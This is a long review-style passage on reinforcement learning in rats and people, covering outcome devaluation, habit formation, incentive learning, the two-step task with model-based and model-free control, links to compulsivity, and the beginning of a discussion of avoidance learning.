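The lever must deliver no food during the test, because if it delivered the devalued food, even a rat with only stored values would soon learn to press less. But any rat gradually stops pressing a lever that no longer works, so experimenters keep the test short, often to a few minutes, and compare the rats with others whose food was not devalued.

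A gentler way to devalue a food is to let the animal eat its fill just before the test. The effect wears off, so the experimenter can test the same animal on another day after it has filled up on something else.

### Whether practice produces habits in rats

In 1982, Adams found that long practice could make the devaluation effect disappear. After the food had made them ill, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less, but rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as rats with no reason to dislike the food, even though the 500-press group had also come to dislike it. Both Daw, Niv and Dayan's theory of competition and the theory that habits grow by repetition predict this pattern.

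Researchers disagree about how reliably extensive training turns actions into habits. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a modelling paper, states that a long series of studies has replicated the effect. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites many studies in which it did not occur. Evidence supports both positions because the amount of training is only one of several things that affect whether an action becomes a habit.

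In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, for example, 44 rats pressed a lever for alcohol. They pressed much less if they had just had alcohol than if they had just had sugar solution, and this was equally true after 50 sessions and after at least 100. Some individual rats became more sensitive to devaluation over time, while others became less sensitive. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, by contrast, 13 rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but had lost this sensitivity by the sixth. Each trial began with the lever sliding into the cage, a conspicuous signal that might have come to trigger a press by itself.

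de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe two other influences. Rats become insensitive to devaluation more readily on interval schedules, where a press pays off only after some time has passed, than on ratio schedules, where a certain number of presses pays off. On an interval schedule, pressing faster earns hardly anything extra, so a rat has less chance to notice that its pressing makes a difference. Rats that can choose between two responses during training also tend to remain sensitive, however long they train.

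More practice can also first increase sensitivity to devaluation and then reduce it. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained rats on an interval schedule for 2, 8 or 16 days, with 10 or 11 rats in each group. Before the test, the rats had an hour to eat either the food they had worked for or ordinary chow. Only the rats trained for 8 days were sensitive to devaluation. Two days is hardly enough time to form a habit through long practice, so the rats in that group may not yet have learned which food the lever brought. A failed devaluation test early in training is therefore poor evidence of a habit, and these rats don't fit the idea that animals start by looking ahead and later stop.

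### Five attempts to produce habits in people

When de Wit and colleagues wrote their paper, only one published experiment had shown an effect of overtraining in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press buttons in a brain scanner to earn two snacks, some for one day and others for three. They then let each person eat one of the snacks until it was no longer appealing. Afterwards, people trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days largely kept pressing for it.

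Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits by extending training.

| Task | People | Training compared | How an outcome lost its worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock to one wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | The experimenter disconnected one wrist |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise in one ear | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | The experimenter removed one earpiece |
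| Press a key to win coins with symbols on them | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal, in the same people | After a "stock market crash", some coins cost points |
| Press a button for M&Ms or Fritos (New York) | 64 | 1 or 3 days, on average 1,897 or 8,642 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| Press a button for M&Ms or popcorn (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 or 3 days, on average 2,105 or 11,407 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |

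In all five experiments, people responded less for the outcome that had lost its value. In the shock experiment, they cut their responses by 74% for the disconnected wrist and by 2% for the other. None of the experiments showed that longer training made people less flexible. The noise experiment came closest to showing this (p = 0.062), but the group with the most training adapted at least as well as the group with half as much. In the experiments with coins and snacks, the data were about four times as probable if training length had no effect on flexibility as if it had one.

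The snack experiments followed Tricomi's procedure closely, but her participants lay in a noisy and perhaps stressful scanner, which may have made it harder for them to act deliberately. De Wit and colleagues also told people every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a snack, whereas Tricomi's participants heard this only on the first day. Her one-day group therefore took the test on the day they heard the instruction, while her three-day group took it two days later. Fading memory of the instruction could explain her original result as well as habit could.

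These failures don't show that people cannot form habits in this way. The groups were large enough to have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the size of Tricomi's, but three days is short compared with the 66 days that people in one diary study took, on average, to form a new everyday habit. People in the snack experiments also kept pressing somewhat for the unwanted snack, possibly because a habit had formed early. A follow-up in Amsterdam makes an early habit less likely. The experimenters asked participants to respond quickly, and only for the snack they still wanted. Out of 27 chances for each snack, participants pressed about 22 times for the wanted one and fewer than 3 times for the other.

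Later studies have also failed to show that longer training produces habits in people. In Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), *Determining the effects of training duration*, four laboratories registered their plan in advance and found no overall effect of the amount of training on habits. Another team repeated Tricomi's task with 123 people and found no effect either. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used the other standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, and also failed to detect habit formation. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, again found that the length of training made no difference. They suggest that many apparent habits arise because devaluation is incomplete, which leaves people with a reason to keep pressing for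 food they still want.

This matters for psychiatry, where researchers have used such tests to argue that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder form habits too easily. A person who keeps responding for an unwanted outcome may have a strong habit or weak deliberate control, and the test alone doesn't show which. Because training had so little effect, de Wit and colleagues think the tests mainly measure deliberate control.

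### A lever that predicts salt

An experimenter can also change what an outcome is worth by changing the animal's body, without letting it experience the outcome again. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, did this with 12 rats. A metal lever slid into the cage with a sound and withdrew eight seconds later. A tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth, which the rats found disgusting. Another lever, with a different sound, came before sugar water, and nothing followed a control lever. The rats could not cause or prevent these events, so the learning was Pavlovian. They had at least 50 pairings and soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes staying pressed against the opposite wall.

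The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went to it within seconds, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pushed it down over ten times as much as on any earlier day, even though the salt had tasted disgusting to them every time they had tried it.

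General excitement doesn't explain the change, because the rats continued to ignore the control lever and approached the sugar lever no more than before. Later that day, the experimenters again followed the lever with the salty water, and the rats showed far more signs of pleasure than disgust. Tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive. After five days with free access to salt, the lever lost part of its attraction (p = 0.011), although the rats had not tasted the very salty water since the test. In other rats, the lever and the need for salt together raised activity in several brain regions involved in motivation, including one that contains dopamine neurons.

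A purely stored value would have stayed negative until the rat had experienced the lever and the salt together in the new state. Robinson and Berridge describe what happened instead with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In simplified form it is

Ṽ = r + log κ + γV′

Here Ṽ is how attractive the cue is now, r is the worth it acquired in training, κ (kappa) is the animal's current bodily state, and γV′ is the discounted value of whatever comes next. In the animal's training state, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the cue keeps its learned worth. Suppose r is −2 and nothing of value comes next. If κ rises to 20, its natural logarithm is about 3, so the cue's attraction becomes about −2 + 3 = 1 and the rat approaches. Multiplying r by κ could not make the cue attractive, because −2 times any positive number is still negative.

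But the same calculation would raise the attraction of the control lever from 0 to 3, and the rats ignored that lever. The change in κ must therefore apply only to the cue for salt. For that, the rat must have learned that the salt lever predicts a salty taste, as well as how unpleasant that taste was.

### Thirst and sugar water

Dickinson and Bernard Balleine obtained what looks like the opposite result. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, even though a thirsty rat should prefer sugar water to dry pellets.

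Other rats were first given sugar water and pellets occasionally in sessions with no lever or chain. Some had these sessions while hungry and later behaved like the rats just described. Others had them while thirsty, and in the test they pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. Dickinson and Balleine call this process incentive learning. A rat has to drink sugar water while thirsty, and learn that it is good in that state, before thirst affects what the rat works for.

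The rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty had never pressed the lever in that state, so they could not have stored a high value for doing so. They must have combined their knowledge that the lever brings sugar water with their knowledge that sugar water is good when they are thirsty. The other rats may have known just as well what the lever did, but their environment model did not include the worth of sugar water when thirsty. An animal can therefore look ahead correctly and still fail a revaluation test because it doesn't know that the outcome's worth has changed.

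The result depends on what the rats have drunk before. When Shipley and Colwill repeated the experiment in 1996 with weaker sugar water, thirsty rats favoured the lever without any special sessions. Dickinson and Balleine found the same with weaker sugar water, and suggested that it tastes much like plain water, which every laboratory rat has drunk when thirsty.

Incentive learning also makes the effects of overtraining harder to interpret. In another set of experiments, experimenters trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then tested them when they were no longer hungry. After moderate training, rats pressed less if they had eaten some pellets while full. After long training, the same experience had no effect, which looks like a habit. But the experimenters traced this resistance to the number of pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, not to their practice at pressing. Overtrained rats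 did press less when they had more time with the pellets while full. Some apparent habits may therefore come from a well-established belief about how good the food is.

### Two explanations of the difference

Neither the salt rats nor the thirsty rats had ever tasted the outcome in their new bodily state, but only the salt rats acted as if they knew what it was now worth. Peter Dayan and Kent Berridge explain this by distinguishing two kinds of model-based evaluation. In the Pavlovian kind, a cue brings to mind the sensation it predicts, and the animal's present state determines how attractive that sensation is. Robinson and Berridge stress that the animal must remember the taste for this to happen, but need not remember it ever being good. The animal uses the other kind when it decides whether to work for an outcome. It then relies on how good the outcome was when it last had it, so it misjudges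 the outcome if it has not had it in its present state.

Pavlovian revaluation does not require looking ahead step by step. A rat could store a prediction of a salty taste and multiply it by the taste's current worth, much as a successor representation combines expected visits to states with their rewards. If a lever predicts one burst of salt, its value is 1 × (−10) for a rat with plenty of salt and 1 × 10 for a rat that needs it.

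Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the neuroscience of motivation, proposed a related explanation in 2024. He thinks the brain learns one general prediction of how good things are about to be, similar to a critic's estimate, and hundreds of more specific predictions about the body, such as an imminent salty taste or nausea. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond to the specific predictions. One of these circuits would make an expected salty taste attractive whenever the animal is short of salt. Leaving this to trial and error would be risky, since a lack of salt can kill.

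An animal can then adapt to a change in its body in two ways. It may have learned from experience that sugar water is good when it is thirsty, so its general prediction already takes thirst into account. Or its specific prediction may stay the same while its innate circuits respond to it differently. Byrnes thinks the salt rats adapted in the second way. Dickinson and Balleine's rats could not, because specific predictions fade quickly as the outcome becomes more distant. Salt reached the mouth the moment the lever withdrew, whereas a rat that pressed for sugar water still had to walk to the dispenser, open a flap and drink.

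A rough calculation shows how much this could matter, although Byrnes doubts that the brain discounts exactly this way. If a specific prediction halves with every step, only about 3% of it remains five steps before the outcome. If the general prediction keeps 90% at every step, 59% remains. The animal would still feel drawn to the lever, but mostly by the general prediction, which its new bodily state cannot alter without experience.

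The best evidence that an action's distance from the outcome matters comes from a 1992 study in which Balleine trained rats to press a lever for food, which they reached by opening a flap. Rats trained while hungry and tested while full pressed the lever often but rarely opened the flap. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. None had eaten this food in the new state, so opening the flap adapted to hunger without incentive learning and pressing the lever did not. The smell of food near the flap might have been responsible, but in more systematic experiments published in 1995, incentive learning mattered only slightly for actions just before the outcome and more for earlier ones.

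Dickinson has told a similar story about himself. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that night. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. The idea of it still attracted him, and he felt no nausea until he was near the stalls. When he put some in his mouth, he gagged. In 2026, Byrnes acknowledged that he had oversimplified this case, since after gagging Dickinson would probably have felt sick just thinking about watermelon. At least in people, some specific predictions may apply to more distant outcomes than he had suggested.

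The flap results also fit Dayan and Berridge's account. A flap with food behind it is both something to open and a strong Pavlovian cue, so a hungry rat may have gone to it for the same reason the salt rats went to their lever.

Experiments on pressing a lever for salt are harder to interpret. Dickinson found that rats needed to taste salt in the new state before they would work for it, which suggests that the difference between the salt rats and the thirsty rats is not only due to salt versus sugar. But in 1968, Krieckhaus and Wolf had found that rats in need of salt immediately pressed more on a lever that had delivered it. To find out why, Dickinson and Nicholas trained two groups of rats in 1983. One group earned salty water by pressing and received plain water for free, while the other earned plain water and received salty water for free. When the experimenters made the rats need salt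 and disconnected the lever, the rats pressed equally often whichever liquid the lever had delivered. They pressed more than rats that did not need salt, and they also pressed more if they had tasted more salt in training. The rats seem to have been responding to a place where they had met salt, and pressing the lever because it was an obvious thing to do there. With only one group, an experimenter could easily have concluded that the rats were pressing to get salt.

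Byrnes raises a simpler explanation but considers it less likely. Robinson and Berridge's rats had never been severely short of salt, but they may have been slightly short of it now and then, and their ordinary food probably tasted a little salty. They could have learned that salt is good when they need it and extended the lesson to a much stronger taste. Raising rats on a diet that kept their salt levels steady would test this.

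Varying the delay would help to separate the two main explanations. If the lever withdrew several seconds before the salt arrived, Byrnes would expect a salt-deprived rat to find it much less attractive. A second test could use a lever that squirted salt into the mouth as soon as the rat pressed it. Byrnes would expect rats to start pressing this lever as soon as they needed salt. If decisions to act depend on remembered worth, as Dayan and Berridge suggest, the rats should first have to taste the salt while they need it. The experimenter would need to make sure that the lever did not also attract the rats as a cue, as it did in the original salt experiment.

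## Choice experiments with people: the two-step task

A devaluation test yields only a few minutes of informative data per animal. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task for people that in effect repeats the test on every trial. Rewards keep changing, and occasionally, by chance, a choice does not lead to what usually follows it. Researchers have since adapted this two-step task for rats, people avoiding pain, neural networks and language models.

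### The task

On each trial, the participant first picks one of two symbols. One symbol leads to a pink pair of options 70% of the time and to a blue pair 30% of the time. The other symbol reverses these percentages. The 70% transitions are called "common" and the 30% ones "rare". The participant then picks one option from the pair that appears, and wins either some money or nothing.

The transition percentages stay fixed, but each of the four second-stage options has its own chance of winning, which drifts a little after every trial and stays between 25% and 75%. An option that pays well now may pay badly fifty trials later, so the participant has to keep learning.

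Daw and colleagues had 17 adults play 201 trials in a brain scanner, with two seconds for each choice. They told participants beforehand that the chances of winning would change, that the transitions would not, and that each symbol led mainly to one pair. Participants had to learn which symbol led to which pair.

### One trial worked through

Suppose all four second-stage options have a value of 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5, and a win counts as 1. A participant picks the "pink symbol", which usually leads to the pink pair. A rare transition brings up the blue pair instead, and the participant picks a blue option and wins. The value of that option rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75.

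A model-based learner now recalculates the values of both symbols. It assumes that it will take the better option in whichever pair appears, so the pink pair is worth 0.5 and the blue pair 0.75:

Pink symbol: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Blue symbol: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

It should therefore switch to the blue symbol, even though picking the pink symbol has just led to a win. A model-free learner that uses the final reward to update the value of its first choice instead raises the stored value of the pink symbol from 0.5 to 0.75, leaves the blue symbol at 0.5, and picks pink again.

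The two methods disagree only after rare transitions.

| What happened on the last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeats the first choice | Repeats the first choice |
| Rare transition, win | Repeats the first choice | Switches |
| Common transition, no win | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, no win | Switches | Repeats the first choice |

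These are tendencies, since earlier trials also affect choices. A failure to win affects the model-based learner's first choice only if the option that failed had been the better one in its pair.

Daw and colleagues allowed for people who use both methods by mixing the two values of each symbol:

Q(a) = w × Q_MB(a) + (1 − w) × Q_MF(a)

Here Q_MB is the model-based value, Q_MF is the model-free value, and w is the weight on the model-based value, which ranges from 0 for a purely model-free person to 1 for a purely model-based one. After the trial above, the pink symbol is worth 0.575w + 0.75(1 − w) and the blue symbol is worth 0.675w + 0.5(1 − w). These are equal when w is about 0.71. A lower w favours repeating the pink symbol, and a higher w favours switching to blue.

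### What people did

The 17 participants' choices combined features of model-free and model-based learning. Participants were more likely to repeat a first choice that had led to a win (p < 10⁻⁸), as a model-free learner would be. But the effect of winning also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare (p < 5 × 10⁻⁵), which a simple model-free learner would ignore. Fourteen people clearly showed the first effect and ten the second, but only seven showed both.

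When Daw and colleagues fitted the mixture to each person's choices, the median w was 0.39, and half of the participants had values between 0.29 and 0.59. The mixture described the choices better than either method alone. With w at 0.39, the pink symbol in the worked trial would have a mixed value of 0.68 and the blue symbol 0.57. Because people's choices are noisy, the fitted model turns this difference into a probability. At the typical level of noise, a person would pick pink again about 64% of the time. Participants also tended to repeat their first choice whatever had happened, as they would if repetition alone strengthened a choice.

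The fitted model-free learner could learn from the final reward, from the value of the option it reached at the second stage, or from both. A parameter called λ (lambda) sets the balance. In the example, λ is 1, so only the final reward counts, but the median fitted λ was 0.57. If the example used 0.57 instead, the stored value of the pink symbol would rise only to 0.64, and the mixture would favour switching once w exceeded about 0.59. The same choice can therefore imply different values of w, depending on the model's other assumptions.

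Rewards change during the task, but transitions do not. As in many older revaluation tests, a person who used a successor representation or rehearsed between trials could therefore pass without looking ahead at the time of choice. A high w shows that a person's choices take account of the transitions, but not when or how the person does the calculation.

### Prediction errors in the striatum

Activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, rises and falls with prediction errors about reward. Many researchers attributed this activity to a purely model-free learner, and the brain scans were meant to test that assumption. If it was correct, the activity should not depend on the transitions, even in people whose choices do.

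Suppose the participant in the example picks the pink symbol again, and another rare transition leads to the blue pair, where the best option is now worth 0.75. The model-free prediction was 0.75, so the prediction error on reaching the blue pair is 0. The model-based prediction was 0.575, so its error is +0.175. Daw and colleagues calculated both errors throughout the task and tested whether the model-based error helped to explain activity that the model-free error did not.

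The signal in the ventral striatum reflected model-based values on both sides of the brain. People whose choices were more model-based had a more model-based signal in the right ventral striatum (r² = 0.28, p = 0.027). Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain may use its environment model to train the critic. A model-free actor could then learn the choices that planning would produce, and later make them without planning.

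The result is open to question. A scanner measures blood oxygen, which reflects several kinds of input to the striatum, so the signal may not come from dopamine alone. Other researchers have since argued that flaws in this type of analysis probably made the signal look mixed, and that better analyses show no model-free prediction errors in the region. Ebrahimi, Musial and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, again found a model-based component there, in 86 people. But they followed Daw and colleagues' method, so any flaw in it would affect their result too.

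### Simple rules that look like planning

A learner can produce the model-based pattern without calculating anything. It can follow the rule "after a win in the blue pair, pick the blue symbol; after a loss there, pick the pink one", with the matching rule for the pink pair. After a rare transition and a win, a learner following this rule switches, just as a model-based learner would.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed in simulations that an agent can acquire this rule by ordinary model-free learning. The agent only has to treat the place and result of the last trial as part of its current situation, and store separate values for the two symbols in each situation. A second agent estimated which side was currently more likely to give a reward and made a fixed choice for each side. Both agents looked model-based under the usual analysis and an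 improved one. They also won more often than a simple model-free agent, so a learner with enough practice has a reason to pick up such rules.

Akam and colleagues ran these agents on a simplified task with only one option on each side. Common transitions happen 80% of the time. One side has an 80% chance of winning and the other 20%, and these chances swap from time to time. In this version, even a simple model-free agent can seem to plan. Suppose the blue side has the 80% chance of winning. If the agent picks the blue symbol, the trial has an 80% chance of ending in either a common transition with a win or a rare transition with a loss. If it picks the pink symbol, the chance is only 20%. Those two results therefore occur mostly after the better choice, which the agent usually already prefers and will probably repeat. An analyst who looks only at the last trial could easily mistake this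 existing preference for a response to the transition.

Researchers can correct for this by accounting for whether each choice was the better one at the time, but the correction does not detect the agents that follow the rules above. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, also found that fairly small changes in the design can make a purely model-free agent produce the supposedly model-based pattern.

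These simulations don't show that people use such rules. Akam and colleagues accept that people who know how the task works plan, and a person who plays 201 trials has little time to discover the rules by trial and error. The problem is greater for animals that need long training, and for neural networks that practise on thousands of versions of the task. Such rules may also help explain reports that people's model-based choices become more automatic with practice.

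### Planning that looks model-free

Researchers can also mistake a planner for a model-free learner. Dezfouli and Balleine propose that people plan with packaged sequences of actions. Someone might decide in advance to press left twice, whichever pair appears after the first press. If they win after a rare transition, they may learn only that pressing left twice led to a win, because the winning screen looks the same whichever pair came before it. They then repeat the sequence, and repeating its first press makes them look model-free.

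Morris and Cushman avoided this problem by replacing wins and losses with scores from −5 to 5. When the only results are a win and a loss, a person can easily think in terms of each sequence's chance of leading to a win. Doing the same with eleven possible scores would mean keeping track of 44 probabilities, so it is easier to remember how many points each route brings. A planner who does this would take account of the transitions even when using packaged sequences. People in these experiments still tended to repeat a rewarded first choice regardless of the transition, so packaged sequences don't explain all the apparently model-free behaviour.

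A more serious objection is that participants may plan but misunderstand the task. Suppose someone believes the transitions change over time. In the worked trial, this person reaches the blue pair and concludes that the pink symbol now leads there 70% of the time. They calculate 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675 for the pink symbol and 0.575 for the blue one, and pick pink again. The choice looks model-free, although they planned it with an environment model, because that model is wrong.

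Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) tested whether misunderstanding matters by giving people more detailed instructions. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, they report that these participants made mostly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, their own account of this work, they add that participants often form incorrect ideas of the task, and that a standard analysis can easily classify such people as partly model-free. A poster of the same name by Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) describes two versions of the task whose instructions used a story to explain the rare transitions. One story featured magic carpets (21 participants) and the other featured spaceships (24 participants).

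This is good evidence that adults can do the task with almost no model-free learning. It is less clear what people in earlier experiments were doing. Some may have planned with a wrong environment model, as Hare and Feher da Silva suggest. Others may have relied on stored values because they found the task confusing, in which case better instructions changed their method instead of revealing it. Either way, a low w could reflect poor understanding of the instructions, which is a problem for using w to compare groups.

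### Little reward for planning

People may also have little reason to plan in this task. Akam and colleagues simulated model-based and model-free agents doing the original version, each with its best settings. The model-based agent won on 55.7% of trials and the model-free agent on 55.8%. Neither did significantly better than an agent that chose its first symbol at random and learned only at the second stage.

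The 70% and 30% transitions explain much of this. Suppose the best pink option wins 65% of the time and the best blue option 55%. The pink symbol leads to the pink pair only 40 percentage points more often than the blue symbol does, so choosing it adds 0.4 × 10 = 4 percentage points to the chance of winning. That is one extra win in 25 trials, and the advantage may drift away before the participant notices it. In the simplified task, where the differences are larger, the model-based agent won 64.9% of the time and the model-free agent 59.4%.

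*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* introduced a version of the human two-step task in which planning earns more. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (Lei and Solway, 2022) describes the design. Each trial starts with one of two pairs of rockets, and each rocket always flies to the same planet. A model-based learner who finds a good reward on a planet can go straight back there using the other pair of rockets, while a model-free learner, which relies on stored values, has to learn about each pair separately. People's choices were more model-based in this version than in the original.

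One explanation is that people put more effort into planning when it earns more reward. But the new version also removed chance from the transitions and introduced losses, and either change might have encouraged planning by itself. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn to adjust their method to the demands of the environment, and concluded that these demands guide the balance between model-based and model-free learning.

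A person may also know how the task works and still not plan. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020, *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*) detected such knowledge from computer mouse movements in people whose choices did not show it. So w describes how much people use an environment model when choosing, and a low w does not mean that they lack one.

Using a single w for each person is a simplification. Lei and Solway analysed four datasets, with 553 people in total, to test whether the balance between the two methods shifts when they disagree. In the worked trial, the model-based values favour the blue symbol by 0.10 and the model-free values favour the pink one by 0.25, a disagreement of 0.35. Lei and Solway expected people to rely more on planning when the methods favoured different symbols. Instead, people's choices became less model-based and more cautious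 as the disagreement grew. They could not rule out that the differences between options within each method caused this. Even so, a person's w may depend partly on which trials they happen to get.

### Model-based input to feelings and quick judgements

If the two methods worked separately, knowledge of the transitions should not affect stored values. Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022) tested this in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*. They added an irrelevant feature to a two-step task and asked people how much they liked it. Winning changed these ratings, but the size and direction of the change depended on whether the person's choice was right in hindsight. People seemed to credit the route most likely to lead to the reward, even if they had taken another. The effect did not occur in people who had not been told how the task worked. This is close to Daw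 and colleagues' idea that an environment model trains stored values, although a liking for an irrelevant feature may not work like the stored value of an action.

Many psychologists also assume that only deliberate judgements are model-based, while automatic ones rely on stored values. Earlier experiments seemed to confirm this. People learned that choosing one fictional social group led to one shape and then to points, while choosing the other led to a different shape and then to a loss. When the experimenters swapped which shape led to points and which to a loss, people could work out which group to choose, but their automatic preference did not change.

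Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025), in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*, repeated this experiment with 751 people and got the same result. People also judged the group that had first brought points to be morally better, and still did after the swap. Their deliberate preferences did not change either. The automatic preference may therefore have come from an opinion of the group that the swap gave people no reason to revise.

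In their next experiment, with 989 people, Melnikoff and Kurdi used pinecones and seeds instead of social groups. One made a machine give food to a cartoon piglet, and the other made the machine give water. Either food or water made the piglet grow, the other made it shrink, and participants wanted the piglet to grow. Some participants then learned that food and water had swapped effects. Others learned that the smallest piglet would now win. Neither group saw the pinecones or seeds again before the test.

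The researchers measured automatic preference with a sorting task, in which people respond faster when things they associate with each other share a key. The score for the originally better item was 0.38 in people for whom nothing had changed, 0.21 after the swap and 0.22 after the change of goal. In the final experiment, people instead judged an unfamiliar symbol just after seeing a picture, so that their feeling about the picture affected the judgement. The score fell from 0.21 to 0.03 after either change.

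These results are hard to reconcile with purely model-free automatic preferences. They also show no sign of a successor representation, since people adapted to the swapped effects as much as to the new goal, whereas people in the experiments by Momennejad and colleagues adapted less well when links changed. But Melnikoff and Kurdi's participants received an explicit explanation of the change and watched ten examples before the test. They could have revised their feelings about pinecones and seeds by then, so they may not have looked ahead when they gave their quick responses.

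### Compulsivity, drinking and self-control

Claire Gillan and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, gave a two-step task and psychiatric questionnaires to two large online samples of the general public. They grouped symptoms that tended to occur together, regardless of diagnosis. People who reported more compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts made choices that were less model-based. Other symptoms, such as those of depression and anxiety, did not have the same link.

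Another online study, *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity*, included 285 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, generalised anxiety disorder or both. Self-reported compulsivity predicted less planning, but a diagnosis of obsessive-compulsive disorder did not. When the analysis included both, the effect of the diagnosis was close to zero.

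The link with compulsivity has held up, but it is very small. Fox, Teckentrup and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology*, pooled five sets of two-step data from 4,990 people, including 1,413 from Gillan's study. Compulsivity and intrusive thought had an effect size (Cohen's f²) of 0.014, meaning they accounted for about 1.4% of the differences in planning that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained. They also tried thousands of other ways of grouping the symptoms, and none did appreciably better. A person's score on the task is therefore almost no help in judging whether they are compulsive. These data also don't show that weak planning causes compulsions, since compulsive people might, for example, be more distracted during the task.

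The task can also miss real problems with planning. Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, who often have trouble planning in everyday life. On the two-step task, 30 of these patients did not differ from patients with damage elsewhere or from healthy people, because none of the groups showed much sign of planning. Ten of the 30 also played a board game in which players try to get four pieces in a row, and they did worse than both comparison groups. They looked fewer moves ahead and more often overlooked important patterns on the board.

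Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether w predicts how well people control their drinking. They followed 67 people with alcohol use disorder for up to a year. Participants used a smartphone to report how much they had drunk every two days and whether they intended to cut down every eight days. Their w was unrelated to the severity of their disorder, but people with a higher w were better at drinking less when they intended to. Scores on tests of reasoning and short-term memory did not correlate with w, so w wasn't simply a measure of general ability. The sample was small, and the study could not show that planning caused the better control.

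Dück, Overmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, studied more ordinary temptations. For a week, 236 people answered questions on their phones eight times a day about whether they had a desire, whether it conflicted with a goal and whether they gave in. Their w did not predict giving in, alone or in combination with impulsivity or compulsivity. An electrical brain response to feedback in the two-step task did not predict giving in on its own either. However, a stronger response went with giving in less often among people with low or average compulsivity, and more often among highly compulsive people. This evidence is weak because the result was marginal (p = 0.033), a simpler model without these combinations described the data slightly better, and no brain or personality measure helped to predict behaviour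 when the researchers analysed only desires that conflicted with a goal. People gave in more often when the desire was strong and less often when the conflict was strong.

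## Learning to avoid harm

A rat that jumps a barrier in time to avoid a shock gets nothing for it, unlike a rat that presses a lever and gets food, so it is not obvious what makes it jump again or why the jumping lasts. *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?* explains that standard theories of reinforcement imply that behaviour should quickly die away once nothing reinforces it, yet avoidance often continues.

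The puzzle applies to avoidance, not escape. An animal escapes a shock by ending it after it has begun, which brings relief. It avoids a shock by responding before it begins, either actively, by jumping when a light comes on, or passively, by holding still. For example, a rat that has received a shock in the dark half of a box will stay in the bright half, even though rats prefer the dark.

### Two-factor theory

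Early researchers thought avoidance was a Pavlovian reflex. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* describes a procedure that John Watson borrowed from the Russian physiologist Vladimir Bekhterev. A person rested a finger on an electrode, and a bell rang two seconds before a shock. Lifting the finger broke the circuit. People first lifted the finger when they felt the shock, but after a few trials they did so at the bell. Unlike Pavlov's dogs, which got their food whether or not they salivated, these people prevented the shock by moving, so the consequence of the action seemed to matter. However, behaviourists did not want to explain an action by an event that never happened.

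Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory, from the 1940s, offered an explanation of how animals learn to avoid a shock when the only apparent result of their action is that nothing happens. An animal first learns to fear a tone that precedes a shock, through Pavlovian learning. It then learns to repeat whatever ends the tone, through instrumental learning, because its fear drops when the tone stops. In this theory, the reinforcer is an actual event, the drop in fear, and avoiding the shock is only a by-product.

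*Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) reviews the evidence against the theory that fear drives avoidance. In one experiment, dogs learned to jump a barrier when they heard a buzzer that came before a shock. The experimenters then sounded the buzzer repeatedly without any shock, which normally removes fear. The dogs should have stopped jumping if the theory were right, but they continued long after the shocks had ended.

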